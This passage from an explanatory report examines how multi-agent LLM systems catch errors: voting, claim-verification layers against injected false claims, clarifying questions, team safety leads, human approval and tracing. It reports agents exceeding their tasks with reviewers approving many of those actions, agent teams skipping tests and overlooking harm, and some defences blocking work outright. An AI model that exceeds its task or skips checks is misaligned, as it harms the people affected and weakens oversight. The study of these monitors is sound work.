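The researchers made separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

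1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model errs once in 1,000 moves. Without voting, it would make about 1,000 errors in about a million moves, so a perfect run is practically impossible. With a lead of two votes, the chance of a perfect run is 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. The actual run had no errors and needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes per step.

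The task suited voting unusually well. Given the strategy, every position had one right next move, and ordinary code could compare the answers. Each prompt contained everything the model needed, so it didn't have to track a long history. The errors were also mostly random. In two runs on the same sample of 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong both times.

Even here, some moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, because they often came from confused reasoning. When the researchers repaired such answers instead, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves.

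Voting on small steps also kept the cost down. If the model were 99% reliable per move and voted on blocks of 1,000 moves, the researchers' formula implies the task would cost more than 10,000 times as much, because the model would rarely produce the same correct block twice. But many tasks don't divide into small steps that each have one right answer. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether the model could carry it out. As Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, a conventional program can solve this puzzle.

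### When the majority is wrong

Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, which lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, sampling until one answer leads by three votes reduces accuracy to 23%.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) warns that voting can entrench a mistaken rule in this way. It tested how well models check mathematical solutions, and majority voting cut one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores from 76.30% to 32.04%. Voting probably didn't cause the whole drop, because a majority vote can reliably get a question wrong only if the model answers it correctly no more than half the time. If the score is simple accuracy, voting alone could have lowered it to about 53% at worst. Something else may have changed too, such as the way the model generated the extra answers.

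Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't identify which one.

A unanimous vote can deserve more suspicion than a close one. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates how often the majority is wrong when nine agents vote yes or no and each normally errs 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If the agents share flawed evidence in one case in ten, and each errs 80% of the time in those cases, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases overall.

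If a team can check only about a quarter of the votes, which ones it should check first depends on how often the flawed evidence misleads each agent. In the second case, checking the closest votes is the right choice, cutting the error rate to 7.93%, compared with 9.06% for checking votes at random. But if the flawed evidence misleads each agent 90% of the time, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. Checking the closest votes then leaves an error rate of 9.98%, compared with 9.41% for checking at random and 6.73% for checking unanimous votes first.

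These gains require a checker that doesn't rely on the same flawed evidence. If the checker is always wrong when the evidence is flawed, checking every verdict in the 80% case leaves 11.80% of them wrong, slightly more than with no check.

### Checking claims one by one

Xie and colleagues' verification layer intercepts every message between agents. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into individual claims, and a smaller language model compares each one with claims the layer has already confirmed. If a claim follows from the confirmed claims, the layer passes it on. If it contradicts them, the layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. If the contradiction remains after a limited number of attempts, the layer removes the claim.

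Many claims are uncertain because nothing confirms or contradicts them. In the fast setting, the layer passes these on with a warning and doesn't use them to confirm anything else. In the balanced setting, it looks for outside evidence only when the claim comes from a hub. In the strict setting, it looks for evidence on every uncertain claim.

The researchers sent false claims into three agent frameworks and compared the layer with three other defences: agents reviewing their own output; AGrail, which checks whole messages; and a control-flow guard, which checks whether one agent is allowed to hand work to another. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones.

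| Defence | No false claim in result | Usable result, no false claim | Tokens per successful run | Tokens per usable result, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 40,000 |
| Layer, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 24,000 |
| Layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 34,000 |
| Layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 62,000 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 181,000 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 83,000 |

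AGrail and the control-flow guard kept many false claims out of the result mainly by preventing the agents from finishing their work. The fast setting uses the fewest tokens of the six once failed runs are counted. The strict setting uses nearly three times as many tokens but produces only five more usable results per 100 runs. A successful run took about 150 seconds in the fast setting and 218 in the strict one, compared with 92 for self-review.

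The paper's headline claim, that the layer prevented infection in at least 89% of runs, is an average. In the worst combination of framework and message, the fast setting prevented infection in only 58.3% of runs.

The layer also has to be able to block claims or send them back. When the researchers let it only flag claims, 3.1% of runs stayed free of the false claim, barely more than the 2.2% with no defence. These runs still used almost five times as many tokens as runs with no defence.

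Most of the defence layer's benefit came from resisting deceptive messages, which is less relevant to honest mistakes. In LangGraph, plain false claims seldom reached the result even without a defence, and with the layer they still did in 4.2% to 7.5% of runs. The layer made a clearer difference in MetaGPT, where it cut the average rate from about 21% to between 0% and 4.2%.

The researchers also built the knowledge base that the layer used for outside evidence, and a company may have nothing as good for its own questions. If the layer confirms a false claim, it will probably let through later claims that agree with that claim and block true ones that don't.

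### Asking the sender a question

Sometimes the receiving agent needs a missing detail rather than a verdict. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 faulty logs of agents working together and sorted the errors at handoffs into four types. In 36.8% of cases, the sender passed on a wrong fact or malformed result. In 29.1%, it left out something important, such as a unit or a condition. In 27.3%, the agents used a name or reference differently, and in 6.8%, the task went to an unsuitable agent.

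They then trained AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message at a handoff and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say. Adding it to four existing frameworks raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points. (The paper's headline figure of 4.69 points comes from using GPT-5 to ask the questions.)

AgentAsk also adds little delay or cost. On school mathematics problems in one framework, it raised accuracy from 93.26% to 94.86%, with 8% more delay and 4.9% more cost. Using GPT-5 as the checker raised accuracy to 95.10%, but added 29% to the delay and 34% to the cost. Using GPT-4o-mini, the same model that was solving the problems, raised it to 94.62%, so the improvement didn't depend on a stronger model supplying the answers.

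Unnecessary questions can slow a system and make it less accurate. When Lin and colleagues removed the training penalty for asking repeatedly, the delay on a programming benchmark rose from 3% to 18% and accuracy fell by 2.21 points. They also report that one question resolved 82.5% of omissions and 75.4% of wrong or malformed results, but they counted an error as resolved if no further question seemed necessary, so the answer may still have been wrong.

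The useful question about the manufacturer's misread chart would be whether the label says 10.5K or 105K, and only the forecasting agent could answer it. But the message "105,000 units" is complete and clear, so a model trained to spot gaps and ambiguities might not ask.

### Who checks the whole?

Dividing work among agents can leave none of them responsible for testing the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same Claude model. The task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it was impossible to do both.

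With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and about 1 and 5 points with the two least capable models.

In the Mythos Preview runs, the teams tested the finished program less often than the single agent did. They also noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 after the researchers statistically accounted for these three behaviours.

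Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The researchers tried reviews by assigned reviewers, other programmers and the manager. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system also helped little. A group chat helped somewhat with the newest models.

The most reliable remedy combined a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, with a named safety lead who could change any part of the program. On average, teams with both caught 32 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams. The lead alone added 26 points and the specification alone added 15, but neither worked consistently across models. The specification didn't increase testing, so it probably helped by making each programmer more cautious.

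These results don't measure mistakes alone, because the two goals conflicted and a team that missed more cases also spent less. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the three behaviours explained less of the difference. A small gap on one task is therefore weak evidence of a small gap on another.

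The finding about reviews still fits what happens in a chain. If each of the manufacturer's agents had reviewed its neighbour's work, they would have found that the production plan matched the forecast and the truck bookings matched the plan. An agent responsible for the whole result would at least have had a reason to look at the sales chart.

### Human approval

People approve many actions they should stop. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the group with ordinary human approval accepted 40.3% of the actions they saw in which an agent exceeded its task (96 of 238). People who had written their own rules for the agent accepted 66.8%. Their rules had already settled some of the requests, so the two groups didn't see the same set of actions. But among the first 94 participants, the rule-writers also blocked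 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach overall, although only 16 of those participants had written rules.

Human approval may also fail because users bypass it or because requests leave out what they need to know. Problems with human review contributed to the trouble in 105 of the 290 reports about agents and files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 80 of them, users had let agents act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. Because these reports describe failures, they can't be used to measure how often approval works.

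The number of requests also affects how well human review works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners gave up reviewing agents' work because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe.

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them harmful. A filter sends 20 of the 500 to a reviewer, including four of the harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 90% of those. On average, this stops 3.6 harmful actions a day. If the reviewer instead sees all 500 and catches only 40% of the harmful ones, the average falls to two. At 30 seconds per action, reviewing all 500 takes more than four hours a day, while reviewing 20 takes ten minutes.

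According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, told a US government consultation that people get used to approval requests and start accepting them without scrutiny. Microsoft argued for sending people only uncertain actions or those with serious consequences. If the filter that selects these actions classifies a harmful one as routine, no person will review it.

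*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and dropping targets that reward volume. It also recommends that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve. The proposals are sensible, but they need testing on people who review agents every day.

A manager at the manufacturer would learn little from a request that only asked for approval to buy steel for 105,000 units. If the request also included the sales chart and last month's order, the manager could assess it in perhaps a minute, which is worth spending on an order this large.

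### Tracing and recalling an error

Some errors will get past every check, so a company also needs a way to find and correct them after release. This requires a record of which sources went into each output and which systems used it. An investigator can follow these records back from the truck booking through the production plan and the forecast to the chart. The company can also follow them forward from the forecast to find everyone it needs to warn.

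Xie and colleagues' layer keeps a record like this for individual claims. It can also rebuild one from old message logs, even if the agents worked without the layer. An auditor can then see which agent introduced a false claim and how it spread.

Records of a claim's sources quickly become less useful when entries are missing. If each handoff has a 90% chance of recording its sources, a path of four handoffs is complete only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Even a complete record shows only where a claim came from, so the claim can still be false.

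Source records can also improve voting. If nine agents agree but all relied on the same document, a checker can count their answers as one piece of evidence. Krishnamaneni recommends tracking shared sources for this reason.

A recall works only if the warning reaches everyone who used the output, which is difficult when some consumers are undeclared. One solution is to give each output an expiry time, after which consumers have to fetch it again before acting on it. They then get the corrected version even if its owner doesn't know they use it. A shorter expiry time reduces how long an error can last, but consumers may have to stop work more often because the source is unavailable.

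Delay makes a recall harder. When Xie and colleagues moved a correction from the second step of a project to the sixth, the error affected an average of 3.9 rounds instead of 1.0. Some effects cannot be reversed, however good the records are, so *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests should show whether an action can be undone.
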